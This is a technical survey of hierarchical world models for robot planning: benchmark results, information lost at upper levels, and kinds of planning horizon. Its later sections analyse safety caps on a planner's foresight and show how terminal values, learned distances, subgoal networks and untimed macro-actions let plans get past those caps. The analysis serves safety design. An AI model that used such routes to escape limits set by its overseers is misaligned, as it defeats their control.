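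*H-JEPA* calls this *selective abstraction* and found it in only some settings. The paper calculated a typical frequency for each part of the scene and divided the highest by the lowest. In one representative ant episode, the body fluctuated about eight times as fast as the position. Across the ant maze, the four rooms and a simulated humanoid, the ratio ranged from 3.1 to 12.7, and level 2 lost information about the fast parts in all three. In a cube-picking task, Push-T and a set of real-robot videos, the ratio was between 1.2 and 1.6, and level 2 lost little.

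The pattern is clear, but it rests on six environments. The three with large ratios involve moving around and the three with small ratios involve handling objects, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the pattern. The researchers also point out that speed is not the same as unpredictability. For example, a wheel turning at a constant rate changes quickly but is easy to predict.

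### How much the extra levels help

The table gives success rates on 50 new tasks per environment, averaged over three trained models. The researchers had chosen the planner's settings using other tasks.

| Environment | Flat | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| Four rooms | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Cube | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Push-T | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

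In the ant maze, the three-level planner did better than the flat planner without looking further ahead in time. At the start of an episode, the flat planner looks 23 planning steps ahead, which cover 115 time steps. The top level of the three-level planner looks only five planning steps ahead, which cover 100 time steps. It therefore has a much shorter sequence to search, and each level below only has to reach a nearby subgoal.

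The rise from 47% to 60% on the cube task may come from training the lower two levels together with a third, or from the different number of candidate plans the planner tried. It cannot come from planning at a third level, because the three-level planner's top level was set to look one step ahead, and the software skips any upper level with that setting.

When Li and colleagues retrained H-JEPA models with the official settings, the original planner solved 45% of ant maze tasks with two levels, 59% with three and 62% with four. With the same models, their learned planner solved 79%, 81% and 84%. Going from two levels to four added 17 points with the original planner but only 5 with the learned one, and 5 points is within the margin of error. The third and fourth levels seem to help partly by making the search easier, which a better planner can also do.

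The training data also mattered. In a separate two-level experiment in the ant maze, the researchers trained the levels one after the other on different recordings. In some, the ant changed direction at random every ten time steps, and in others it walked purposefully towards nearby goals. The planner succeeded in 67% of tasks when level 1 was trained on random movement and level 2 on purposeful movement, 2% when the two were swapped, and 40% when both levels were trained on the full mixture. The lower level apparently needs recordings of many kinds of movement, while the upper level needs recordings of behaviour that stays consistent over longer periods.

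### Why Push-T got worse

*H-JEPA* suggests that the deeper Push-T models had too little training data. Each training example for a four-level model has to span at least 121 time steps of a single episode, compared with 16 for the flat model. Push-T episodes last 125 time steps on average, so many are too short to use. The three-level model was trained on 58% as many examples per pass through the data as the flat model, and the four-level model on 14%. In the ant maze, where episodes last 400 time steps, the four-level model was trained on 73% as many.

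Li and colleagues instead blame the 40-step jumps. Another result in *H-JEPA* supports the scarce-data explanation for the four-level model. Planning with level 1 of that model alone, which involves no long jumps, succeeded in just 1% of tasks, so the bottom level had evidently not learned properly either. In the three-level model, level 1 alone succeeded in 31% of tasks and the full hierarchy in 17%, so the upper levels made a usable model worse. Either long jumps or scarce data could have caused that drop. Training on longer Push-T episodes would help to separate the two causes, but neither paper does this.

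### A better measure of distance

In a maze, a useful latent distance to the goal would reflect the length of the path around the walls. At level 1, the latent distance to a chosen spot in the ant maze was nearly the same from almost every other position, so a planner far from the goal could not use it to tell which way to go. At higher levels, the distance rose smoothly along the corridors. A learned distance like this partly serves as a terminal value.

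The map shows only one trained model, but a planning test points to the same conclusion. The researchers took the level-1 world model from each hierarchy and used it for flat planning, without upper-level plans or subgoals. They changed only the latent space in which the planner measured distance to the goal, keeping the predictions and search settings the same.

| Environment and planner | 2-level model | 3-level model | 4-level model |
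|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms: flat, level-1 distance | 9% | 43% | 69% |
| Four rooms: flat, best upper-level distance | 39% | 71% | 72% |
| Four rooms: full hierarchy | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Ant maze: flat, best upper-level distance | 31% | 22% | 27% |
| Ant maze: full hierarchy | 39% | 73% | 63% |

In both environments, every model did better with at least one upper-level distance than with the level-1 distance. But in the ant maze, the three-level model reached only 22% success this way, compared with 73% when all its levels planned. In Push-T, changing the distance made no clear difference. In the cube task, measuring distance at levels 3 and 4 roughly halved the success rate. In these last two tasks, the upper levels had lost little that the probes could detect, so there was less to gain from measuring distance there.

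To test what separate latent spaces add, the researchers trained a version of HWM with the same code, data and number of levels as three-level H-JEPA. H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as HWM in the ant maze, did moderately better at the cube task, and was about equal in the four rooms and Push-T. HWM still beat the flat planner on average in all four environments, so splitting a long task into short ones helps even when no level discards anything.

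Recordings of successful episodes suggest why. If a distance measures progress well, it should fall steadily as an expert approaches the goal. The researchers scored how steadily each distance fell, from 0 (no relation to progress) to 1 (a perfectly steady fall). Level-1 distance to the final goal scored between 0.48 and 0.75, depending on the environment, while distance to the next subgoal scored between 0.89 and 1.00.

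### When scenery is the easiest thing to predict

In the simulated tests, the camera and background never changed. DROID, a collection of videos of people operating robot arms, has a new scene, new lighting and new objects in almost every recording. Even the single-level model failed when trained on these videos with the same objective, and its latent states encoded the room but not the robot.

Suppose the encoder assigns a different vector to each room and outputs it for every frame filmed there. The next latent state then always equals the current one, so the predictor can reach zero error by copying its input. SIGReg doesn't prevent this, because the vectors for different rooms can together form a bell curve. *H-JEPA* calls this solution *slow-feature collapse* and proves that it exists for any penalty that depends only on the overall distribution of latent states, provided there are enough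 different scenes. In the simulated tasks, encoding only a single fixed background would have given every frame the same vector, which SIGReg would have penalised.

The pressure that removes the ant's legs from the upper levels also applies here. The paper proves that a level's prediction error can't fall below the variance in the next latent state that remains once the full state of the world and the robot's action are known. An encoder therefore raises this minimum error when it keeps an unpredictable detail, but not when it keeps a motionless wall. Training keeps what is predictable, which matches what matters for the task in only some environments.

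In all fifteen models trained without a remedy, predictions ended up barely depending on the robot's actions. Replacing the true actions with those from another video changed the predictions by less than 5%.

The remedy is an *inverse-dynamics* term. Another small network receives two consecutive latent states and predicts which action the robot took between them. If both states only describe the room, the network's best prediction is the average action. The researchers scaled the actions so that this prediction has an error of about 1, and the objective multiplies the error by 50 or 100, so this kind of collapse adds a penalty of about 50 or 100. SIGReg was still necessary, because without it the latent states collapsed in the ordinary way whatever the weight of the new term.

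The method needs recordings that include the robot's commands. A substitute that needs only video rewards latent states for changing over time. It stopped the predictor from copying its input, but the resulting plans were no better than keeping the arm still.

The DROID evaluation compared planned arm movements with the human operator's in 16 clips of about seven seconds each. DROID has no simulator, and nobody ran the plans on a robot. A score of 100% means the arm would follow the operator's path exactly, 0% is as good as not moving, and a negative score is worse. One collapsed model ended at −81%, while comparable models with the inverse-dynamics term averaged 31%. A two-level H-JEPA with the term did better than both a flat model with the term and a two-level HWM, and used less computation than the flat model.

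A higher score on this measure does not guarantee a completed task. The researchers checked it in the simulated cube task, where no attempt below a certain score succeeded, but most above it also failed. In a simulated drawer-closing task, the score correlated moderately with how far the drawer closed. The DROID results are therefore reasonable evidence that the second level improves plans, but not of how often a real arm would pick up the object. HWM, by contrast, has results from a physical arm.

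### Steps of fixed and variable length

Each H-JEPA level moves ahead by a fixed number of time steps, whatever is happening. For the cup robot, one of these jumps might end halfway through closing the gripper, while several others might pass with the robot in an empty corridor. The paper suggests training upper levels on segments of varying length, which may give better subgoals.

*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another planner with fixed steps, which leaves actions out of the upper level altogether. Its upper model turns random noise into a state that the robot could reach within a set number of time steps, and the planner searches for the noise that leads towards the goal. The planner then uses a lower-level world model to work out the actions. Success was 135% higher than with a single-level planner. Zhou and colleagues had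 to penalise extreme noise values, because the search could otherwise find "wormholes", predicted jumps that no robot could make.

Compressing actions can also cause problems. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* reports that sorting chunks of actions into a limited set of types generally worked poorly. This may be because one abstract action then stands for many movements with different results, which makes the world appear more random at the upper level than it is.

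A hierarchy can also learn when its long steps should end. *Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics* (Gumbsch, Sajid and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called THICK. Part of its low-level latent state is a short vector called the *context*, and training penalises every change to it. The context therefore tends to stay constant until an event alters what the model should predict next. In a small dungeon game, it changed when the agent found a key, picked it up, opened a door or left the room. In a robot-arm task, it changed when the arm grabbed a door handle.

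The higher level of THICK predicts only these changes. It takes the current state and one of a small set of learned abstract actions, and predicts the situation just before the next change, the low-level action that triggers the change, the reward collected on the way and the time elapsed. This higher level, too, loses detail. When it predicted that the agent would leave a room, the reconstructed image was blurry and did not show the exact layout, although the lower level still predicted the next frame accurately.

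THICK uses the predicted time to discount later rewards by γ once per primitive action, as the option models of Sutton and colleagues do.

In the dungeon games, Gumbsch and colleagues used THICK's long predictions to help train a flat agent, which matched or beat the same agent trained without them in every game. The benefit was larger in games with more intermediate goals. In the robot tasks, THICK's higher level searched for a sequence of abstract actions and passed a subgoal to the lower level, replanning only after the context changed. THICK collected more reward than a flat planner when rewards were rare or the task was long, and about as much on a short task with frequent rewards.

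In THICK, designers can control the length of a high-level step only indirectly, through the weight of the penalty on context changes. This weight ideally needs tuning for every task, although one value worked across similar tasks.

Wang and colleagues' planner, which gives each subgoal a step budget, handles time differently. Training shapes the latent space so that distance reflects how long a subgoal will take, but the world model never outputs that duration. One loss term penalises any primitive step that moves the latent state by more than a small amount κ, and another requires the jump for each subgoal to be at least as long as a learned minimum m. If both held exactly, the subgoal would need at least m/κ steps. With κ = 0.1, for example, a jump of 0.5 would take at least five steps. A third term puts subgoals in the right order by comparing how long they took in practice.

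Adding these terms raised the average reward from 22.8 to 31.6 on route planning, but by only 3% on a task about spreading influence through a network. Most of the improvement on both tasks came with a single minimum distance shared by all subgoals. Learning a separate minimum for each subgoal added a little more, but that difference could be due to chance. The planner also beat Director, whose manager acts at fixed intervals, but the two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of variable steps. Nobody has yet tested an H-JEPA with learned step lengths against one with fixed steps.

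### Checking a plan that leaves things out

A robot's top-level plan is short and covers the whole task, so someone might inspect it for safety before the robot moves. None of these papers tests such a check, but their results suggest that a check at the top level can't enforce a rule about a detail that level has discarded.

Suppose the ant must never bend a knee past a certain angle, and two situations differ only in that angle, with one breaking the rule. If the top-level encoder gives both the same latent state, any check based on that state gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one. The probes showed a gradual loss of detail rather than a complete one, so in practice such a check would become unreliable before it became useless. In the object-handling tasks, where little was lost between levels 1 and 2, it might still work at level 2. A designer would have to probe for each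 detail a rule depends on, at the level where the check runs.

The lower levels keep the detail but do not look as far ahead. When the top level of the three-level ant planner looks 100 time steps ahead, level 1 looks only 10 ahead. No level predicts the legs in detail for the other 90. Level 1 could check the knee rule again each time it replans, every ten time steps, which would catch a bad movement shortly before it happened. That is enough if the ant can move its leg differently, but not if the top level has already sent it into a passage too narrow to walk through with straight legs.

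Long steps also leave gaps between predicted states. A plan at level 4 contains one predicted state every 40 time steps, and a THICK plan contains only the moments around a change of context. Under either plan, the robot could cross a forbidden patch of floor without any state in the plan showing it there.

The training data determines which details disappear, regardless of what anyone considers important. The distractor in the four rooms had no effect on the agent, so losing track of it did no harm. A route planner's top level might also lose track of a person walking around a warehouse, because sudden changes of direction are similarly unpredictable. But people who block the robot's path affect where it ends up, so the model may be more likely to learn to represent them.

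The inverse-dynamics term does not solve this, because it only protects information about what the robot's own actions change. *H-JEPA* cites an earlier experiment with several dots, in which an inverse-dynamics model kept track of the dot the agent controlled but lost track of a stationary one. Designers could add a similar term that forces every level to retain people's positions. The top level would then represent where a person is now, but it still could not predict where someone who moves unpredictably will be 40 time steps later.

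## Does hierarchy make a horizon bound meaningless?

A limit on how far a plan extends may look easier to impose than a check on what the plan contains, because it does not require the top level to represent details such as knees or bystanders. Whether such a limit is meaningful in a hierarchy depends on which of the four horizons it restricts. A limit on search depth becomes almost completely ineffective. A limit on reach, measured in seconds, remains meaningful as long as every step has a maximum duration. The evaluation horizon stays the same if designers discount per unit of time, but can grow enormously if they discount per decision. Pursuit time depends on the loop around the planner, so extra levels don't change it directly.

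### Search depth

Let Δ be the duration of a primitive action, and let s₂, s₃ and so on be the strides of the levels above the lowest. One step of level 2 lasts s₂ × Δ, one step of level 3 lasts s₃ × s₂ × Δ, and each further level multiplies by its own stride. If the top level, number L, looks D of its own steps ahead, the reach of its plan is

D × s_L × … × s₃ × s₂ × Δ.

Some systems need one more factor because even the lowest level groups several primitive actions into a step. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026), for example, describes a two-level planner in which each low-level step covers f environment steps. Each high-level step covers k low-level steps, or k × f environment steps.

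Suppose a robot receives 10 commands a second and plans at five levels with a stride of 10. The top level plans 20 steps ahead, and each lower level plans 10 steps ahead, just far enough to reach its next subgoal.

| Level | Length of one step | Search depth | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | 10 | 1 second |
| 2 | 1 second | 10 | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 10 seconds | 10 | 100 seconds |
| 4 | 100 seconds | 10 | about 17 minutes |
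| 5 | 1,000 seconds | 20 | about 5.5 hours |

Each level plans at most 20 of its own steps ahead, but the top-level plan covers 200,000 primitive actions. A flat planner would need a rollout of 200,000 predictions to cover the same time, while the five levels need rollouts totaling 60 predictions. The next motor command can still depend on an outcome five hours away, because that outcome affects which subgoal the top level picks first, and that subgoal guides the levels below.

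A rule of "at most 20 steps at any level" would allow even more than this. If every level may take H steps towards its target, as in Hierarchical Actor-Critic, then k levels can cover H^k primitive actions. With H = 20 and five levels, that is 3.2 million actions, or 3.7 days. Seven levels could cover about four years. Limiting the number of levels as well would not help much, because designers can choose longer strides. Three levels with a stride of 100 have a top-level step of the same length as five levels with a stride of 10.

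The planning settings in *H-JEPA* show the same effect on a small scale. The table gives the top level's search depth at the start of an episode, with the reach in time steps in brackets.

| Environment | Flat | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 23 (115) | 12 (120) | 6 (120) | 3 (120) |
| Ant maze | 23 (115) | 9 (90) | 5 (100) | 3 (120) |
| Push-T | 15 (75) | 8 (80) | 4 (80) | 2 (80) |

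In the four rooms, search depth falls from 23 to 3 while reach stays almost the same. Search depth alone would wrongly suggest that the four-level planner had by far the shortest reach. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes this approach as the general method for long tasks, which world models make tractable by "changing the unit of planning" rather than by rolling out further.

A bound on search depth still limits how many decisions a plan can combine, and so how intricate the plan can be. But the slow schemes that worry safety researchers can be simple. "Gather resources, wait, use them" takes three steps if the steps are long enough. A bound on steps per level therefore does almost nothing to limit how far ahead a system plans unless it comes with a bound on the length of each step.

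### Reach

A limit on reach caps how far into the future a plan may extend, for example at ten minutes. Adding levels cannot loosen such a limit, because it is set in minutes rather than steps. In the five-level example, a ten-minute limit would rule out the top level, where a single step lasts almost 17 minutes, but the level below could still plan six steps of 100 seconds. If all steps have fixed lengths, anyone who knows those lengths can check the limit by multiplying them by the number of steps planned.

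Hierarchy also doesn't change a deadline set in base time steps. *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms in Finite-Horizon Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (2023) considers a task that ends after H time steps and options that all last τ steps, so the agent makes H/τ decisions. In a task of 600 time steps, the agent makes 12 decisions with 50-step options and six with 100-step options, but the task ends at step 600 in both cases.

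Options of variable length can take a plan past the horizon limit. If the cup robot plans to drive to the kitchen door, wait for it to open and fetch the cup, the search depth is three, but the plan has no maximum duration because a locked door may never open.

An option with a constant chance of stopping has no longest possible run, so a short average duration does not bound the horizon. The policies in the jumpy planner of Farebrother and colleagues stop this way, except the last, which runs until the robot replans or the episode ends.

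An inspector may also be unable to tell from the model how long a step takes. In the option models of Sutton and colleagues, each entry combines the probability of reaching a state with the delay before reaching it. With γ = 0.999, an entry of 0.76 could mean certain arrival after 274 steps, or a 76% chance of arriving almost immediately and a 24% chance of never arriving. To tell these apart, the inspector would need a separate prediction of the duration, such as the one THICK makes.

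HWM's macro-actions have no stated duration either. The robot arm's plans probably stay near four seconds, the length of the longest training stretches, but the planner doesn't enforce this.

If every option has a maximum duration, the horizon is bounded again, because a plan of D options covers at most D times that maximum. *Per-Decision Option Discounting* (Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues, 2019) assumes such a maximum for its proofs and notes that designers can guarantee it by stopping options after a set number of steps. The maximum has to be counted in base time steps, not in calls to other options, because an option that can call up to 20 others, each limited to 500 steps, can run for 10,000 steps.

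*OptionZero* (2025) describes a planner for Atari games that learns its own options, up to a maximum length. Raising that maximum from one action to three increased the average depth of the search tree by 6.22, and raising it from one to six increased the depth by 10.4. The planner also learns when to use options, and many of its searches relied mainly on single actions, so the maximum is not a typical length.

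### Evaluation horizon

A plan that ends after ten minutes can still be chosen for its effect on much later outcomes if its last state is given a terminal value. The evaluation horizon, which is how far ahead outcomes count when plans are compared, therefore needs its own limit. A discount factor provides one only if it is clear what counts as one step of discounting.

If a horizon bound counts base time steps, as in the option models, adding levels to the hierarchy does not change it. Any policy that chooses among options also determines a flat policy, and Sutton and colleagues define the value of the policy over options as the value of that flat policy. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a 100-step option multiplies the value of everything after it by 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

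At γ = 0.99, the usual measure of the evaluation horizon, 1/(1 − γ), gives 100 steps, but it is only a rule of thumb. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more exactly, as the number of steps that contain all but a fraction ε of the discount's total weight. For a constant γ and a fixed ε, this number is log ε / log γ, rounded up, and it stays the same throughout the agent's life. The first 100 steps hold 63% of the weight, and it takes 459 steps to reach 99%.

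If the designers instead apply 0.99 once per decision, the same rule of thumb gives a horizon of 100 decisions. When each decision starts an option of 100 steps, that is 10,000 time steps. Adding a level whose steps each consist of 100 such options, again with a discount of 0.99 per decision, extends the horizon to a million time steps. Each further level of this kind multiplies the horizon by another 100, although γ is still 0.99 at every level. HIRO's manager and the planner of Wang and colleagues both discount once per decision.

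Designers have reasons to prefer this convention. Harutyunyan and colleagues treat the shrinking weight of long options as a defect, because an agent with carefully built long options remains as short-sighted as one without them. They illustrate this with an agent that must choose between a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. If the rewards are 1 and 2 and γ = 0.99 per time step, the agent prefers the larger reward only if it is at most 68 steps further away. If the discount instead applies per decision and one option leads to each reward, both rewards shrink by the same factor, so the agent prefers the larger one at any distance.

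Their proposal splits the discount into three factors. The first applies to rewards that arrive while an option runs, the second reduces the value of what follows for each time step the option took, and the third reduces that value once per decision. If the second factor is set to 1, the option's duration no longer affects the value of what follows.

They tested this in grid worlds of increasing size, with rewards of 1 and 2, and judged the resulting plans by a discount factor so close to 1 that distance hardly mattered. Plans made with the ordinary per-step discount got worse as the grid grew, while those made with the per-decision discount did equally well at every size. The grid was simple and the options were supplied in advance, but the result follows from the arithmetic and should not depend on those details.

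The per-decision discount can also make learning more reliable. When an option's duration is random, γ raised to that duration varies between trials, so an agent with few trials gets a noisy estimate of the option's effect. Dropping the per-step factor removes this source of noise, which helps most with options that always end in similar places, such as a particular doorway. A designer trying only to reduce estimation errors could therefore lengthen the evaluation horizon a hundredfold.

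Discounting per decision is compatible with a fixed horizon if designers adjust the factor to the length of the step. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026) does this for a simulated engine, where the time between decisions differs between experiments. It sets γ so that

1/(1 − γ) = T/Δt,

where T is the desired horizon in physical time and Δt the time between decisions. For T = 100 and Δt = 10, this gives γ = 0.9.

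The formula works well when steps are much shorter than the horizon, but for a step as long as the horizon it gives γ = 0, so nothing after the first step would count. Top-level steps in a hierarchy can be that long, so it is safer to raise the base discount to the power of the step's duration. A base discount of 0.99 then becomes 0.904 for a ten-step decision and 0.37 for a 100-step one, the same values as in the option models.

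### Pursuit time

None of these limits stops a system from making another plan. In the ant maze, H-JEPA's first plan covers between 90 and 120 time steps, depending on the number of levels. The ant executes ten steps, the planner starts again from the new image, and this repeats for up to 350 time steps. The flat planner has the same limit. Raising it to 35,000 would not require changing any of the world models.

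A planner with a reach of ten minutes can likewise work towards one goal for a year if it replans every minute and nobody withdraws the goal. The flat cup robot would spend that year beside the sofa, whereas one with a higher level that supplies useful subgoals could fetch the cup. Hierarchy can therefore increase what a planner achieves in a long pursuit time without extending that time.

A planner does not always need a long reach to pursue a distant goal, as FF-JEPA showed with its series of nearby subgoals. Limiting the reach of such a system constrains it very little, because the knowledge of the distant goal is in the network that proposes the next subgoal.

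The evaluation horizon may also change during a long run. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a theoretical work on ideal agents, compares several choices. One sets the horizon to the time left in the agent's known lifetime, so it shrinks to zero by the end. Another makes the horizon grow in proportion to the time the agent has been running. At a ratio of one to one, an agent that has run for a year looks a year ahead.

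For an agent of the second kind, the evaluation horizon measured on the first day does not predict the horizon on the hundredth day, even if nobody adds a level or changes a setting. A fixed end date avoids this problem, unless someone reissues the same goal with a new date. H-JEPA's planner behaves somewhat like an agent with a known lifetime, because its top level plans fewer steps ahead as the episode nears its end.

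### How far published systems reach

The plan lengths of hours and years in these examples are calculated. But current hierarchies with learned world models plan over seconds of robot movement or, in simulation, over at most a few hundred time steps. The table shows how far ahead the top level plans at the start of a task.

| System and task | Top-level plan | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| HWM, real robot arm | 2 macro-actions of varying length | Up to about 4 seconds |
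| H-JEPA, DROID videos | 12 steps of 0.6 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
| HWM, Push-T, goal 75 time steps away | 5 macro-actions of varying length | Roughly 30 to 90 time steps |
| H-JEPA, ant maze, three levels | 5 steps of 20 time steps | 100 time steps |
| H-JEPA, four rooms, four levels | 3 steps of 40 time steps | 120 time steps |
| HWM, longest maze paths | 47 steps of 10 time steps | 470 time steps |

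The figures for HWM's arm and for Push-T assume that macro-actions last about as long in planning as they did in training.

HWM's maze planner has the longest reach in the table, and its second level did extend how far the system planned. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* lists a horizon of at most 250 time steps for the flat planner on the same paths. The top-level model was trained on sequences of only six steps, so a 47-step plan uses it well beyond its training length. The maze is an easy case for this because the moving object is a single point and the walls don't move.

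Planners that use existing policies or learned options have a similar range. In the jumpy planner's tests, jumps averaged 50 to 100 time steps. *OptionZero* found that options of three or six actions were enough for Atari games. Silver and Ciosek's Tower of Hanoi planner reached much further, but only with an exact model of the puzzle.

*vjepa2-hwm*, an independent reimplementation of HWM's top level, suggests that predicting further ahead doesn't automatically lead to longer successful behaviour. One step of its model predicts the scene between a quarter of a second and four seconds ahead. On recordings outside its training data, a single step was more accurate than a chain of short predictions at all 16 distances tested. Its plans also agreed better with a human operator's first movement when the goal was three seconds away. But in a simulated reaching task, both the hierarchical planner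 and the flat one failed in all 20 attempts. The hierarchical planner did bring the arm closer to the target, from 12.9 to 9.9 centimetres on average. The developer blames the lower level, which hardly moved the arm at the start of an attempt.

Data is another obstacle to very long steps. H-JEPA's training method requires recordings that contain at least four consecutive top-level states. For the five-level robot with a stride of 10, four states span three top-level steps, or 30,000 primitive actions, so every training example would have to be an unbroken recording of at least 50 minutes. Many Push-T episodes were already too short for a four-level model, and the robot recordings used for HWM are short clips.

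Jumpy models may avoid this requirement because they train on single recorded steps, but their errors grow with the length of the jump. In the largest ant maze, some predicted jumps passed through walls. Training the model to predict consistently across discount factors made this less common.

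## Can the top level be capped, and what gets past a cap?

Designers can cap how far ahead the top level searches, and they can often confirm the cap by reading the code. But the system may still work towards something beyond the end of its plans, because a plan's score can depend on what happens after the plan ends.

Suppose an agent can invest once, at any time, paying 1 immediately and receiving 10 after 30 base time steps. Its planner has a perfect model, looks 20 steps ahead, adds up the rewards in that window and replans at every step. Any plan that includes the investment scores −1, because the payment arrives after the window ends, while doing nothing scores 0. At the next step, the window and the earliest possible payment have both moved forward by one, so the scores are the same. The agent never invests, however long it runs, and the cap makes it miss a profit of 9.

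The planner could also be the top level of a hierarchy, as long as the limit of 20 counts base time steps. If the limit instead counted top-level steps of ten base steps each, the window would cover 200 base steps, and a plan that includes the investment would score 9.

### Four kinds of cap

| Cap | What the design needs | What the code shows | What depends on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of levels, strides and search depths | Steps of fixed length at every level | The reach of the longest plan | What the score of the plan's last state stands for |
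| Timeout on every option | A clock that stops the option from outside | The longest run of each option | Whether the option's model takes the timeout into account |
| Discount or deadline in base time | The same rule at every level and in the training of value estimates | The rule | How far ahead the value estimates look in practice |
| A run that ends and discards its goal and memory | A separate program that ends the run, and a full list of what the agent stores | When the run ends and what the program deletes | What the trained networks retain from earlier runs |

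The first cap is the easiest to check. In *H-JEPA*, the number of levels, their strides and the top level's search depth are settings. When the system replans as it goes, each lower level looks ahead exactly one step of the level above, so the settings also fix how far the lower levels look. An inspector can read all of this without examining the trained networks.

A timeout takes more care, because the designers have to retrain any option model that was learned before the timeout was added. Suppose the agent has an option called "invest and wait for the payment", and someone adds a timeout of 20 steps. The option now stops before the money arrives, so it should score −1. But the old model still predicts a profit of 9, so the planner will choose the option.

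A discount is a weaker cap than a deadline. With γ = 0.99 per base step, the payment of 10 after 30 steps is worth 7.4 at the start, which is above the cost of 1. The designers would have to lower γ to about 0.926 to make the investment unattractive, and even then a payment of 1,000 after the same delay would be worth about 100.

Ending the run limits how long the agent can pursue a goal. If every run lasts 20 steps and nothing afterwards counts, even a perfect planner should turn down an investment whose benefits come later. This limit works only if the agent's value estimates also exclude rewards after step 20.

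### What a terminal value does to the cap

Now let the planner add a terminal value, learned from longer experience in which the payments did arrive, and let γ be 0.99. If the agent invests now, the plan ends 20 steps later with the payment ten steps away. That last state is worth 10 × 0.99^10, or 9.0, and the whole plan scores

−1 + 0.99^20 × 9.0 = 6.4.

A plan that does nothing for 20 steps ends with the offer still open. The offer is worth 6.4 at that point, or 5.2 when valued from the start of the plan. Investing immediately is better than waiting, so the agent does that, even though its search still covers only 20 steps.

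It would do the same with a search of one step. Let V*(s) be the most discounted reward that any policy can collect from state s over an unlimited future. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γV*(s′) ],

where s′ is the state that follows action a. An action that reaches this maximum is the first move of a best possible endless plan. An agent that knows V* can therefore compare single actions, take the best one, and repeat this in the next state. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, presents this as the common basis of receding-horizon control and game programs such as AlphaZero, which searches some moves ahead and scores the final positions with a trained network.

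Control engineers usually minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, so they speak of a terminal cost. *Adaptive Horizon Model Predictive Control and Al'brekht's Method* (2019) describes the ideal terminal cost as the optimal cost over an infinite horizon. A good terminal cost allows a shorter search, so an inspector who sees a short search may be looking at a far-sighted planner.

The terminal cost doesn't have to be exact, either. In *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026) explain, citing Bertsekas, that even a few steps of search correct much of the error in an approximate terminal cost. In their simulations of motorway traffic, a truck that planned one step ahead crashed in 86 of 100 episodes without a terminal cost and never crashed with a learned one.

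A second step of search also eliminated the crashes, so avoiding them did not require much foresight. The results for driving quality are less clear. The best version, which combined three steps with the learned cost, had an average cost of 329 per step, against 754 for five steps without it, but episodes varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. Hamze and colleagues also tried a terminal cost calculated by simulating a simple driving rule for another 10 or 20 steps. The longer simulation led to more crashes at every search depth because the rule was a poor guide to what would happen, which suggests that extending a terminal value further ahead helps only if the value is still roughly right.

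To hold, the cap must also cover the terminal value. A designer could remove the terminal value, but in control engineering terminal costs also help to prove that a system is stable. Bertsekas gives a sufficient condition for stability, which is that in every state the terminal cost is at least the cost of the best next step plus the terminal cost of the state it leads to. *Adaptive Horizon Model Predictive Control and Al'brekht's Method* notes that a controller can also be stable without a terminal cost if its horizon is long enough. A designer who wants both a short search and no terminal cost may therefore lose the guarantee of stability.

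A milder repair is to use values that count only a fixed number of further steps. Let V₀(s) be 0 for every state, and let

V_k(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + V_(k−1)(s′) ].

Then V₁ covers one more step, V₂ covers two, and so on. A planner that searches five steps and scores the last state with V₁₅ makes the same choices as one that searches 20 steps. It rejects the investment because the payment is still 25 steps away when its search ends, and V₁₅ covers only 15 of them.

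Ordinary value learning has no such count. It trains the network's estimate for one state on the reward plus its own estimate for the next state. Repeating this carries distant rewards back to earlier states, step by step. An inspector would have to look for the count in the training code, since it can't be read from the finished network.

How much this repair reduces performance depends on the task. For the truck, V₁ with a one-step search would amount to the two-step planner that never crashed, but for the investor, using V₁₅ removes the whole profit.

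### Distances, stored goals and new options

A planner without rewards can get past the cap in the same way if its measure of distance to the goal reflects the remaining path. Suppose the investor's goal is to hold the payment, and a network estimates how many steps away that is. A plan that invests now ends ten steps from the goal, and a plan that does nothing ends 30 steps away, so the planner invests. Singh's learned step count had this effect on a planner with a short search. Distances in H-JEPA's upper levels, which increase along the corridors of a maze, can have some of the same effect.

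The corresponding fix is to score only whether the plan reaches the goal within the window, and to treat all other final states as equally bad. This would remove the signal that guides planners like HWM and H-JEPA towards distant goals, and the cup robot would end up beside the sofa again. A cruder distance measure is a compromise, but it would be hard to show that it contains no information about the route.

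Keeping the goal across replanning does not by itself get an agent past the cap. The investor without a terminal value can keep its goal for a year and still never invest. But the window blocks a plan only if the part of the plan inside it looks bad. If the investment also paid 2 after ten steps, the investor would accept it for the 2 and receive the 10 as well. A long project in which every stage yields a net gain within 20 steps would get past the cap in the same way.

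A network that proposes subgoals can supply such stages even if they bring no reward. If it was trained on recordings of successful investors, it may propose "own the investment" as the next state to reach, and a lower level with a short search will carry this out. FF-JEPA reached distant goals this way.

Limiting how long an agent pursues a goal requires a separate program to end the run and delete the goal, the subgoals and any notes the agent has stored. For tasks longer than one run, a person then has to check the progress and set the next goal. That may be the purpose of the cap, but it removes much of the benefit of automation. Trained networks and changes to the outside world also remain after the deletion. A subgoal network trained on long projects would propose the same next stage in the following run, so designers would have to choose its training data with the cap in mind.

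Macro-actions without a stated duration, like those in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, can get past the first cap. If a macro-action stands for "invest and wait", a single step reaches the payment. This can be fixed by giving the model the duration as an input, adding up the durations in each plan and rejecting plans that are too long. The lower level also needs a clock, or it may take longer than planned. These limits can interrupt a robot at a bad moment, such as while lifting a cup, so the system would need a safe way to stop.

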